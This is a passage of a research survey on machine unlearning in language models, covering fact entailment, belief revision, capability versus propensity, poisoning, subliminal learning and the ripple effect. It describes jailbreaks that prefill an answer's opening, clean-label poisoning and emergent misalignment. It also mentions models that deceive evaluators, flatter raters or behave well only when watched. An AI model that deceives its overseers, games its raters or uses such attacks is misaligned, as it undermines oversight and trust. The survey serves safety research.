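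Their remedy adds the model's own most confident answers to the forget set. In the same setting, one version modestly raised a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness, from 0.58 to 0.61, against 0.64 for the retrained model. The remedy uses the model's confidence to decide what counts as the same fact, and a confident answer may also contain harmless information that nobody asked to remove. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object more generally that lowering the probability of target words disrupts the words that follow. They propose fine-tuning on augmented data instead.

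Li and colleagues aim for a model that gives low probability to the forget answers and their rephrasings, and otherwise behaves as it did before. What the model should forget therefore depends largely on which sentences count as rephrasings. "She mainly writes in English" clearly does. "American readers don't need a translation of her books" conveys the same fact only to someone who knows which language most Americans read, so it is partly an inference.

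### Entailment and entities

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That sentence doesn't name the capital, but anyone who also knows that the tower is in Paris can infer the forgotten fact. A model that keeps both facts about the tower therefore still holds the forgotten fact indirectly. The developer would have to remove one of those two facts, and a user who asked where the tower is would be surprised that a request to forget a capital had affected the answer.

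A request to forget a person or thing is even vaguer. "Forget Stephen King", another example from Yoon and colleagues, could refer to the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. A simple rule would be to remove every statement containing his name. This would remove his entry from a list of people born in Maine, which seems harmless, and leave the plot of *Carrie* intact, because a summary need not mention the author. The right scope depends on who is asking. A publisher would care most about long quotations, whereas King, in a privacy request, might want the model to forget his address but not mind it recommending his novels.

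### Giving up a conclusion

The philosophers Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson addressed the problem of entailment in their classical theory of belief change, published in 1985 and usually called AGM after their initials. One of its operations, contraction, gives up a belief without replacing it. The person must then be unable to derive that belief from what she still believes, and she should otherwise keep as many of her beliefs as she can.

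Suppose she wants to stop believing that A is C's grandparent, and that she derived this from three other beliefs:

- A is B's parent.
- B is C's parent.
- If one person is a parent of a second, and the second is a parent of a third, the first is a grandparent of the third.

She can block the conclusion in three minimal ways:

| She gives up | She keeps | What else she can no longer work out |
|---|---|---|
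| A is B's parent | B is C's parent, and the rule | That A is a grandparent of B's other children |
| B is C's parent | A is B's parent, and the rule | That C is a grandchild of B's other parent |
| The grandparent rule | Both parent facts | Who anyone's grandparents are, in any family |

She could also give up two of the three, but she would lose more than necessary. If someone had also told her outright that A is C's grandparent, she would have to give up that belief and any one of the three. She cannot logically keep all three, but she has no logical reason to drop one rather than another.

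AGM leaves this choice to a ranking of beliefs that comes from outside the logic. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) cite the usual advice to give up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information, but add that philosophers have not agreed on a single standard for choosing. In the example, the advice protects the grandparent rule but doesn't help much in choosing between the parent facts. It could also give the wrong result in a privacy case, because if B's parentage is the secret, the first fact must be removed however much it explains.

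The theory also includes a disputed requirement called recovery: if she gives up a belief and later accepts it again, she should get back everything she lost. This requirement is possible because AGM assumes that a person believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Someone who believes that A is B's parent therefore also believes that if A is C's grandparent, then A is B's parent. She can keep this conditional when she gives up the parent fact, and it restores the fact as soon as she hears again that A is C's grandparent. (The same assumption adds a fourth minimal option to the table, in which she drops both parent facts but still believes that they are true or false together.)

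Critics find this unreasonable. A could be a grandparent through C's other parent, and hearing that A is a grandparent doesn't show which of C's parents is A's child. She avoids the problem if she stores only the three listed beliefs, without all their consequences, because recovery then fails. Recovery would be a fault in a forgetting method, because a user could type in the forgotten conclusion and the model would supply the private premise.

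### Experiments on deducible facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned a version of this problem into a test. They say that a method deeply unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

- K is the set of facts the model knew before.
- U is the set of facts the method removed.
- R is a fixed list of logical rules.
- Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules, including the facts themselves.

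Because the rules stay fixed, the method cannot drop the grandparent rule. If the model holds the grandparent fact directly, two minimal sets remain, each consisting of that fact and one of the parent facts. Wu and colleagues count a method as successful if it removes either set. Recall is the share of facts removed from the minimal set that the method comes closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. Suppose a model holds ten facts, including these three. If a method removes only the grandparent fact, its recall is 1/2 and its accuracy is 1. If it also removes one parent fact and one unrelated fact, its recall is 1 and its accuracy is 7/8.

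Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They trained four existing language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on these facts. They tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, task vectors and the method Eldan and Russinovich used on Harry Potter. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten others. For over half the facts in the dataset, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

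Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of other facts. Also removing the facts that implied it was much harder, and no method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which retained 77% of the other facts once recall had reached 0.8. With the method from the Harry Potter work, models retained between 7% and 21%. Even these figures overstate the methods' success, because the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 1, including at 0.8.

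The damage was also poorly confined to relevant facts. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because family relationships are closer to the target. This suggests that the methods spread forgetting to similar facts, whether or not those facts help to imply the target.

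These were small models, recently trained on invented facts, and the methods had no retain set to limit the damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on relationships the models had probably learned in ordinary training. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out if it remembers that Arthur is the father of both. For each target fact, Wang and colleagues searched the model for chains of facts leading from one character to the other, both by asking it questions and by reading names from its internal layers that were missing from its answers. On Gemma, including those unmentioned names raised the share of targets with at least one valid chain from 76% to 93%.

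They then had to choose which link to cut in each chain. They used a minimum cut from graph theory, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain that the search found. They weighted each fact by the model's confidence in it, so the method favors removing facts with lower confidence.

Wang and colleagues took the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains as targets and compared three forget sets. The forgetting score gives a chain 1 if the model now gets one of its facts wrong, and otherwise the proportional drop in confidence in its weakest fact. The other columns show how often the model still gave its original answer about nearby facts outside the supporting chains. These are the results for negative preference optimisation:

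| Forget set | Qwen, forgetting score | Qwen, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma, forgetting score | Gemma, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Removing every supporting fact gave Gemma a perfect forgetting score but also broke the model, which scored zero on a test of general reasoning. Removing only the minimum cut avoided this damage but produced much weaker forgetting. On Qwen, removing only the targets already disrupted most of the chains, perhaps because some of the 100 targets were links in one another's chains. Results also worsened as the list of targets grew. For Qwen, the average score across five forgetting methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

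Both studies test which supporting facts the model retains, not whether it combines them. AGM assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of her beliefs, but language models fail to derive many consequences of the facts they retain. A developer concerned only with what the model outputs unprompted might accept leaving in two premises that it never combines. Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts both premises and makes the deduction himself, so the model's weak reasoning doesn't protect against him.

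### Facts that only make each other likely

In the family examples, the premises imply the conclusion, but most facts are connected more loosely. Suppose Susan asks a company to make its model forget that she is an architect. The model still contains the fact that she studied at a school of architecture, which makes it likely but not certain that she is an architect. Should the probability it assigns to "architect" now be the same as for any graduate of that school, or for any adult? A probability of zero would be odd enough to reveal her profession. AGM can't be used to choose the probability, because it treats a belief as something a person either has or lacks.

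Hase and colleagues study model editing, in which a developer changes a fact that a model states, such as the title of a singer's latest album. They mention unlearning sensitive information as one use. They prefer a Bayesian standard, which uses degrees of belief, but argue that it still leaves the right answer unclear for language models. Several of the twelve open problems they list apply directly to forgetting.

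The rational response to new information depends on what else the reasoner believes. Suppose every raven anyone has seen is black. If only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black, but if billions remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. To judge whether a model has responded rationally to an edit, researchers would need to know its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had taken these into account.

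Many changes also leave several possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it would be unclear where a model should say he lives. Hase and colleagues expect the same problem with many claims of the form "it is not the case that X". Forgetting X is a weaker change than learning that X is false, since the model need only become unsure. But nobody has said how unsure it should be, or how it should divide its confidence among the alternatives.

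Asking people does not settle what follows from a fact either. If biologists find a new species and a model learns that the species is a vertebrate, the model's estimate of the probability that the species is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. When annotators split into two camps, the average of their answers may not match anyone's view.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by millions of authors may imitate whichever author fits the prompt, so a fact removed in one context could still appear in another. Training to predict the next word also doesn't obviously teach a model to revise its beliefs. A model can express confidence both through the probability it gives an answer and through words such as "I am 80% sure", and a method that lowers the probability might not change the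 words.

Researchers built a small artificial setting in which the correct response to an edit was known. They generated sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose how the facts were related, so that a person's school, for example, made some occupations more likely. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gave the exact probability that each related claim should have. The language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, and edits to it generalised poorly to related facts.

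This shows that researchers can set an exact standard if they write the rules of the world themselves. Even then, the standard would help less with forgetting. Bayes's rule specifies how to update beliefs on a piece of evidence, but many earlier beliefs can lead to the same later ones, so nobody can recover the earlier beliefs from the later ones alone.

### Whether a knowledge graph can settle the scope

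A company could write its facts down as a knowledge graph, a network of people and things joined by named relations, fix a list of rules, and define the target as whatever lets someone derive the forgotten fact. Two engineers would then agree on what the target includes, an auditor could check their answer, and any disagreement would be about a rule that everyone could read. This seems reasonable for a family register or a customer database, and it is much better than leaving the scope unstated.

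Choosing the rules is difficult, even for family relationships. Wu and colleagues open by deducing that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child because her husband is Wyatt's father, but she might be his stepmother. Under another of their published rules, B is A's child if B's wife is A's child, though most people would call B a son-in-law. The method removes facts that don't imply the target if the rules are too loose, and misses deductions if there are too few rules. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six kinds of reasoning that could lead back to a forgotten fact, including using an alias and eliminating alternatives. For example, a model has not forgotten where Susan lives if it retains the facts that she lives in one of four cities and that she doesn't live in three of them.

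The graph also has to be complete. Wu and colleagues used invented families partly because real databases have gaps. For example, a database may record that one country borders another but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues found 1,376 valid chains by searching Gemma and 2,794 by searching their reference graph, which was built from the novels. Deciding whether a chain supports a fact also takes judgement. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a language model used as a judge produced a possible route from the politician Benjamin Butler to the Greenback Party through a city and a campaigning company. It also missed some chains that human raters found.

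*GONE* (2026) uses a graph to set the scope of forgetting. It aims to remove one fact while preserving facts within a few steps of the same subject that are "topologically and semantically orthogonal" to the removed fact. Distance in the graph is easy to compute, but someone still has to decide which nearby facts are unrelated in meaning. The main graph-based results use Wikidata, where relations are fairly precise. ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, is used only for secondary tests because its ambiguity makes chains of reasoning unreliable.

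Even with a complete graph and perfect rules, someone would still have to make the choice in the grandparent table. An algorithm can minimize the total weight of the facts it removes only after someone has assigned each fact a weight, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to what a person wants hidden. If the model has high confidence that A is B's parent and lower confidence that B is C's, Wang and colleagues' method will remove the second fact, even if the first is the secret.

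These graphs also work best for facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Arthur is Ron's father". Making an explosive is closer to a skill built from many facts, and the company would want its model to keep most of them.

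## Capabilities and behaviours as targets

A company that wants its model to be unable to help make an explosive wants it to lose a capability. This capability involves more than facts, because making an explosive also requires choosing among methods, putting the steps in order and noticing when one has gone wrong. The company might instead want the model to stop answering when strangers ask about bombs. Answering them is a behaviour, and a model can lose it while keeping the capability.

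### What a model does, tends to do and can do

A behaviour is a type of response to a type of prompt, such as giving a working procedure when someone asks for one. A model's propensity for the behaviour is how often this happens in ordinary use. Its capability is what it can do when somebody draws out its performance as well as possible. For a model M and a behaviour B:

propensity = the average of Pr[M responds to x with B], over prompts x from ordinary use

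capability = the highest Pr[M produces B] that any method in E achieves

E is a list of ways to draw out performance. It might include rewording the request, writing the first words of the answer for the model, or training the model further on a stated number of examples.

Suppose three models give a working procedure this often (the figures are invented):

| Model | Plain request | Best prompt anyone has found | After a little further training |
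|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Cannot | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Can but seldom does | 0.1% | 80% | 95% |

A dozen plain requests to each model would probably produce nothing useful. But if a million people asked the model that seldom complies, it would give out about a thousand procedures. An attacker with the best prompt gets just as much from the model that refuses. Only the model in the second row has lost the capability, and even that depends on E. Almost any model could relearn the subject with enough further training, so "cannot" has no definite meaning until someone states a budget. A company can exclude further training from E only if it keeps the weights private.

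Real models show the same gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse 100 harmful requests and then tried 100 different ones. The model complied with 17% of the new requests when they were put plainly, and with 88% when the attacker also wrote the opening words of the answer. For a comparison model without the refusal training, the figures were 25% and 87%. The training had made the model somewhat less likely to comply and had done nothing to stop an attacker who could choose how the answer began. *RippleBench* (2025) likewise describes refusal training as teaching a model to avoid certain outputs without removing the underlying capability. (These percentages come from a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful. They don't show that anyone could follow the instructions successfully.)

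### Dangerous skills from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is usually a localised fact or pattern, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes across several fields. A harmful capability can therefore arise from pieces that are each harmless on their own. One of their examples is a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts. A developer who searched the training data for dangerous documents might find none.

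A family fact that can be deduced from other facts usually has a limited number of chains of reasoning leading to it, and a developer can try to break each one. Practical skills tend to offer many more routes. Suppose that making a certain explosive takes five steps and that ordinary chemistry offers four ways to do each. There are then 4⁵, or 1,024, complete routes, and removing a published recipe eliminates one of them. To eliminate them all, the developer has to remove all four ways of doing at least one step, which makes the model worse at every harmless task that uses any of the four.

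Barez and colleagues add that a model which has lost one synthesis might produce another that is harder to detect, though they don't report an experiment in which this happened. A model might also have learned every relevant fact and still be poor at planning a long procedure, in which case removing one synthesis would help a good deal. That protection weakens as models get better at reasoning, even if nobody adds dangerous text to their training data.

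Removing the most explicit material can still be worthwhile. A model that has to work out a procedure must produce more intermediate reasoning than one that can recite it, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes and gives people monitoring it more to read. But removal makes misuse harder, not impossible, so a developer who uses it for this purpose should set a target for how much harder misuse must become.

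### What a prompt can put back

A user can also supply a missing piece. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to do a new task from a description or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after forgetting and X̂ the forbidden material, the attacker wants a prompt for which

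M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

The changed model then responds to the forbidden material much as the original did.

Their illustration builds concepts, called theorems, from a small set of basic features, called axioms. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat. A zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it uses them for other things. A user can therefore define a new word for a big, striped cat and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove a feature such as "striped", and then the model could no longer reason properly about zebras. Removing "cat" wouldn't be enough, since the user could define that too.

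The same happens if a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user can describe a substance's properties under another name, and a model with enough chemistry and reasoning skill can work out how to make it. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this is possible even after exact retraining. A better forgetting method would not help, because no method can remove a concept more completely than never having trained on it.

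The test of deep unlearning for family facts required that a forgotten fact k not follow from the facts the model retains, K ∖ U, by the rules R. To cover prompts as well, the requirement would have to be

k ∉ Ω((K ∖ U) ∪ P, R) for every set of facts P that a user might supply

If P can be anything, no model meets the requirement, because the user can type in k. But a user who does that already knew k and has gained nothing. The requirement makes sense only with some limit on what the user already knows or has, such as "a user with school chemistry and no recipe". A capability target therefore has to describe the person the company is worried about as well as the model.

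In the tiger case, the user supplies the entire definition and the model only applies it. The bomb case is much more worrying because the user knows only what he wants, and the model works out how to get it. Shumailov and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiments, so they don't establish how often current models could work this out, or how much expertise the user would need.

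They conclude that developers who use unlearning to control content also need filters on prompts and answers. They admit that filters have limits too, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. A user can also divide a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Teaching the model that a subject is off limits has another drawback, because when the model refuses to explain one particular recipe, the user learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

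### Examples that show a behaviour and examples that cause it

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition of concept removal in which S^full is all the training examples that "capture" a behaviour, and the goal is a model like one retrained without them. "Capture" could mean that an example shows the behaviour or that it causes the behaviour. The distinction makes little difference for many concepts, since a model learns to write about Quidditch, for example, from text about Quidditch. In other cases, the examples that show the behaviour differ from those that cause it, so what counts as successful removal depends on which meaning is used.

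The company in the earlier example trained its model, without permission, on someone else's step-by-step mathematical solutions. Yoon and colleagues call a competence a "derived capability" if the model plausibly gained it from the forget set and it extends beyond the examples there. They recommend testing for it with new mathematics problems, because a model could refuse all the original questions and still benefit from the training. The unauthorised solutions show mathematical reasoning and help to cause it, as do textbooks the company used lawfully. If S^full contains everything that shows mathematical reasoning, the reference is a model with almost no mathematical ability. If it contains only the unauthorised solutions, the reference is the model the rights holder wants, though it may still be quite good at mathematics. The licence has to determine which documents to remove here, because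 the behaviour doesn't distinguish the solutions from the textbooks.

Data poisoning shows more clearly that examples of a behaviour can differ from the training examples that caused it. An attacker plants training examples so that the model later misbehaves, for instance by mislabelling one chosen image. In a clean-label attack such as Witches' Brew, the planted images have correct labels and tiny changes that alter what the model learns, so a person sees nothing wrong with them. A developer who collected examples of the misbehaviour would have images that the trained model mislabels, but none of the planted ones.

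Finding the planted examples may not be enough either. The corrective-unlearning experiments of Goel and colleagues showed how badly methods can fail when the developer has found only some of the corrupted data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) gave the methods an easier task, with a forget set made up entirely of poisoned examples. They tested the methods on image classifiers and language models, using attacks that lower overall accuracy, attacks on particular predictions, and attacks that add random noise to training inputs. The methods often left the effects in place. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that the methods show some signs of usefulness, but conclude that they currently offer "limited benefit over retraining". The definition gives a clear reference in this case, a model retrained without the poison, but the methods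 fail to match it.

Researchers have made some progress on both problems. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the abnormal behaviour back to the training examples responsible. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved selective synaptic dampening, the method that had removed poison from a small sample, and cut its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a behaviour that nothing in its training data shows. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. If S^full contains the examples that show a love of owls, it is empty, and the definition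 requires no change to the model. If it contains the examples that cause that love, it consists of thousands of lists of numbers that no reader could distinguish from harmless ones. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Whether a list belongs in S^full therefore depends on the model that will train on it and cannot be determined from the data alone.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the training exchanges asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such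 as a security class. A developer who wanted to remove the hostile answers would miss their cause if she searched the training data for hostility, because the exchanges that produced them were about programming. Once she had traced the cause, she could easily identify the right reference, which is the model before it was trained on those exchanges.

One way to repair the definition is to choose S^full by its effect. Let C be the smallest part of the training data D for which

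propensity for B of A(D ∖ C) ≤ τ

where A is the training algorithm and τ is the highest propensity the company will accept. This handles the owls and the insecure code without asking what any example looks like. It also has drawbacks. Finding C by trial would mean retraining the model an enormous number of times. The answer may not be unique either. In the main poisoning test of Goel and colleagues, 100 poisoned images out of 500 were enough to keep the attack working. If, say, 50 would not be enough, then removing any 450 would do, and the definition doesn't favour one choice over another or require removal of the last 50. Nor would it always pick out the data a person would blame. If a model learned to manipulate people partly from novels, the smallest set might include a large part of literature.

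### Capabilities that come from everything

For some capabilities, no choice of S^full makes sense. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such capabilities from their definition and give the example of edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of things in an image. Almost any photograph helps to teach it. If S^full is the whole training set, the reference is an untrained model, which lacks all the other learned capabilities too.

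Language models have abilities such as following an argument or planning several steps ahead. Barez and colleagues rank unlearning targets by increasing difficulty, from the effect of a particular data point, through knowledge spread over many documents and knowledge whose safety depends on context, to capabilities that combine several basic skills. Bomb-making spans most of this scale. A developer can list documents that contain recipes, but not the documents that taught the model to adapt a recipe when an ingredient is missing.

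As a safety tool, concept removal works best for narrow capabilities with distinctive training data. It is less suited to planning and persuasion, which are among the capabilities that would worry people most in a very capable model, because it's hard to see which documents a developer would leave out to prevent either.

### When forgetting one harm reduces others

In the cases discussed so far, the examples in a forget set have mostly covered too little. But forgetting can also spread beyond the intended target, sometimes helpfully. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect. For example, a model made to forget theft can also lose its instructions for making bombs.

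They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and randomly put 100 in the forget set. For each, they had one language model write a harmful answer and another write a refusal. The retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations. They applied several methods to a Llama and a Mistral model without using any jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), then attacked the models with the other 100 requests. In the Llama results below, every column but the last gives the share of unseen harmful requests that produced a harmful answer. The last gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused.

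| Training | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | Attacker writes the opening | Automated rewording | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 25% | 67.8% | 87% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusals only | 17% | 54.3% | 88% | 69% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 0% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 15% | 29.6% |

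RMU and Circuit Breaker both disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful answers. Safe Unlearning combines a form of negative preference optimisation with training on refusals. All three made the model far less likely to answer harmful requests it had never seen, whereas refusal training alone did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmful answers resembling one another even when the questions differ. Jailbreaks make the same request look very different, so a model trained to refuse certain questions may still answer disguised versions of them. The harmful answers, however, form a cluster separate from harmless ones in the model's internal representations, and they share steps (using a false identity, for instance) and stock openings such as "Here's a plan".

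Several details suggest that Safe Unlearning made the model less willing to explain how to make a bomb, rather than making it forget how. After unlearning, the probability of "Here" as the first word of one harmful answer fell from 0.23 to about 2 in 100 billion. At the start of an answer about Japanese business etiquette, the same word's probability barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model had learned to avoid the word when a harmful answer was about to follow. The zero in the column where the attacker writes the opening shows that the change affected more than the first words, but it could still be a change in willingness.

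The perplexity figures support the same conclusion. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 100 means that each word is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely words. For harmful answers to unseen questions, perplexity rose from 1.7 in the unprotected Llama model to about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. A model that knew nothing about bomb-making would still predict an English sentence about it far better than random guessing would. The model predicts these answers worse than random guessing after Safe Unlearning, so it must in some way recognise them. This argument doesn't apply to RMU, whose perplexity of about 34,000 is better than random guessing.

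Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, offer further evidence of this kind. They subtract a task vector made by training a copy of the model to be harmful. Part of that training pairs each harmful question with harmful answers to other questions. These pairs can teach only a general tendency to respond with harmful text, not how to do what the question asks, yet they credit this part of the training with lowering the rate of harmful answers. The finished models also gave fewer harmful answers to unseen prompts.

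Triantafillou and colleagues interpret the ripple effect as removing "the ability to respond in a harmful manner" by unlearning only some examples of it. "Readiness" may be a better word than "ability". All the attacks described above work through the prompt, so they don't show whether a little further training would bring the answers back. Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 harmless questions close to the forgotten material, such as how a city's water supply works when a forget example was about contaminating one. The Llama model answered 97% of them helpfully and the Mistral model 99%. This is good for users, but it also means the models largely retained the parts of a dangerous procedure.

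The effect was weaker where harm is harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model on 240 questions from 16 categories of risk, and many of the failures involved discrimination, hate or harm to children. Sorting people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result without any explicitly harmful sentence. Whether other responses counted as failures depended on the policy applied, as with a request to build a chemical sprayer, which a farmer or a poisoner might make. A persuasive article that denies an atrocity can be written in so many ways that there is no fixed set of steps to forget.

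A company that wanted its model to refuse crime in general would welcome the ripple effect, but the same effect would be a mistake if the company wanted to remove only theft, even though the forget set would be identical. The effect can also damage harmless knowledge. *RippleBench* uses "ripple effect" for any unintended change to related knowledge, such as getting worse at biology after forgetting biological threats. In *Eraser* (2024), a Llama 2 model trained to forget bomb-making could no longer give specific uses for potassium nitrate, though the original had listed nine. That model had gone through only the forgetting step, without the training that *Eraser* adds to protect general knowledge, which may be why it did worse on such questions than Zhang and colleagues' models.

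### Removing dishonesty without removing the idea of it

Dishonesty is a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way across many subjects. A developer who wants to remove it still wants the model to know what lying is. The model may need to warn a customer about a fraudulent email, follow the plot of *Othello*, or notice that a user is making up a story to get around its rules. It also needs the concept of deception to judge whether its own answer would mislead someone.

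Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with security. Removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe, because a model without a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in new code, including code it writes itself.

A developer can often tell from a sentence alone whether it expresses a fact she wants a model to forget, but she can't tell whether it is a lie. "The tests all passed" is a lie if the speaker knows that they failed, a mistake if she misread the results, and true if they did pass, so the same sentence could belong in the forget set or the retain set. Dishonesty depends on whether the speaker believes what she asserts, and training text usually records only the assertion. Applying this definition to a language model is harder still, because researchers disagree about whether it has beliefs.

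It also matters who is speaking. A fraud investigator's manual, a novel about a con man and a conversation in which an AI assistant deceives its user all contain lies, but only the last shows the assistant doing what the developer wants to stop. If the developer put all three in the forget set, the model might lose its understanding of deception as well as its tendency to deceive. If she used only the last, the model might learn to avoid lies only in similar conversations. A better plan would be to include the manual and the novel in the retain set, or to keep every kind of example and label the dishonest ones, so that the model learns to recognise them and can avoid producing them. Labelling leaves the capability to deceive intact, however, so it isn't a form of forgetting.

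Some dispositions come from training that contains no clear example of them. Developers often train models on pairs of answers that people have ranked, and people tend to prefer the longer answer, so models learn to write too much. No single pair produces this habit, since in many of them the longer answer was better. To remove the cause, the developer would have to decide for each pair whether length had misled the person who ranked it. A model could learn to flatter or mislead its raters in the same way, from thousands of judgements that were individually reasonable.

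### Whether removing knowledge can correct a model's values

Barez and colleagues conclude that value alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it, "cannot be reliably modified through targeted knowledge removal alone". They reason that alignment emerges from the model's broader knowledge and capabilities, so there is no separate part to remove.

The reasoning is weaker than the conclusion, because a property can depend on many parts and still change a lot when someone alters a few of them. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, 6,000 programming exchanges were enough to change how a model answered questions about humanity. The ripple effect was an improvement that came from 100 forget examples. Safe Unlearning does more than remove, since it also trains the model on refusals, but RMU and Circuit Breaker had similar results without a refusal term. Targeted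 forgetting can clearly alter a model's conduct well beyond the forget set.

Barez and colleagues suggest using unlearning more indirectly, to remove the knowledge some models have about their own training and testing. A model with bad aims could use this knowledge to behave well only while developers are watching. Removing it might prevent the deception, or reveal what the model would do without that knowledge. The model would still have the same aims, but it would have lost one means of hiding them.

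Making a model forget a behaviour in one area can change its behaviour in others. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forget how to refuse requests in a single area, safety. As intended, the model then described making a nail bomb as an easy home project. It also began to give biased answers about religion, although the forget set did not include bias. It had previously declined to guess which of two people was stricter in their faith, but after the unlearning it chose the Muslim.

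The spread was harmful in that experiment but mostly helpful in Zhang and colleagues' work. Researchers can offer explanations afterwards, such as the clustering of harmful answers inside the model, but a developer would need to know in advance which tendencies a forget set will affect and in which direction. The ripple effect was also weakest for bias and for requests whose harm depends on judgement, which are the cases closest to what people usually mean by values. On present evidence, a developer can use forgetting to make a model refuse a recognisable kind of request more often, but can't yet rely on it to give the model a chosen character.

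## What makes information or behaviour undesirable

A company might want its model to forget a bomb recipe because it is dangerous, a novel because a publisher owns it, and Susan's phone number because she asked the company to remove it. An engineer can put all three in a forget set and run the same code, but she can't judge the results in the same way. The publisher mainly cares what the model outputs, while Susan may also care whether anyone can tell that the company once held her number.

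### Each reason has its own test

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, claim to be the first to argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. They consider three reasons for removing images from a classifier's training data:

- If the labels reflect a bias, the model should never give those labels to those images again, so its error on the forget set should be as high as possible.
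- If mislabelled images have led the model to confuse two classes, it should stop confusing them, including in new images.
- If a person wants her data deleted, the model's error on that data should be as high as a retrained model's and no higher.

The upper limit for privacy protects against membership inference, an attack in which an outsider uses a model's answers to work out whether a record was in its training data. If a model does unusually badly on Susan's photograph, the outsider can tell that someone made it forget her.

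These tests can conflict, as Kurmanji and colleagues found with their own method, SCRUB. It trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set, which raises the error on the forget set. In one experiment, they removed 100 images of a single class from a model trained on ten classes. An attacker then tried to tell the forgotten images from images the model had never seen, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against a retrained model, 65% against the original and 78% against the model after SCRUB. SCRUB was the most consistent method by the standard for bias, but here it made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were in the original model. The researchers mostly fixed this by saving the model after each pass through the data and going back to a version with a more ordinary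 error on the forget set, which reduced the attack's success rate to 59%.

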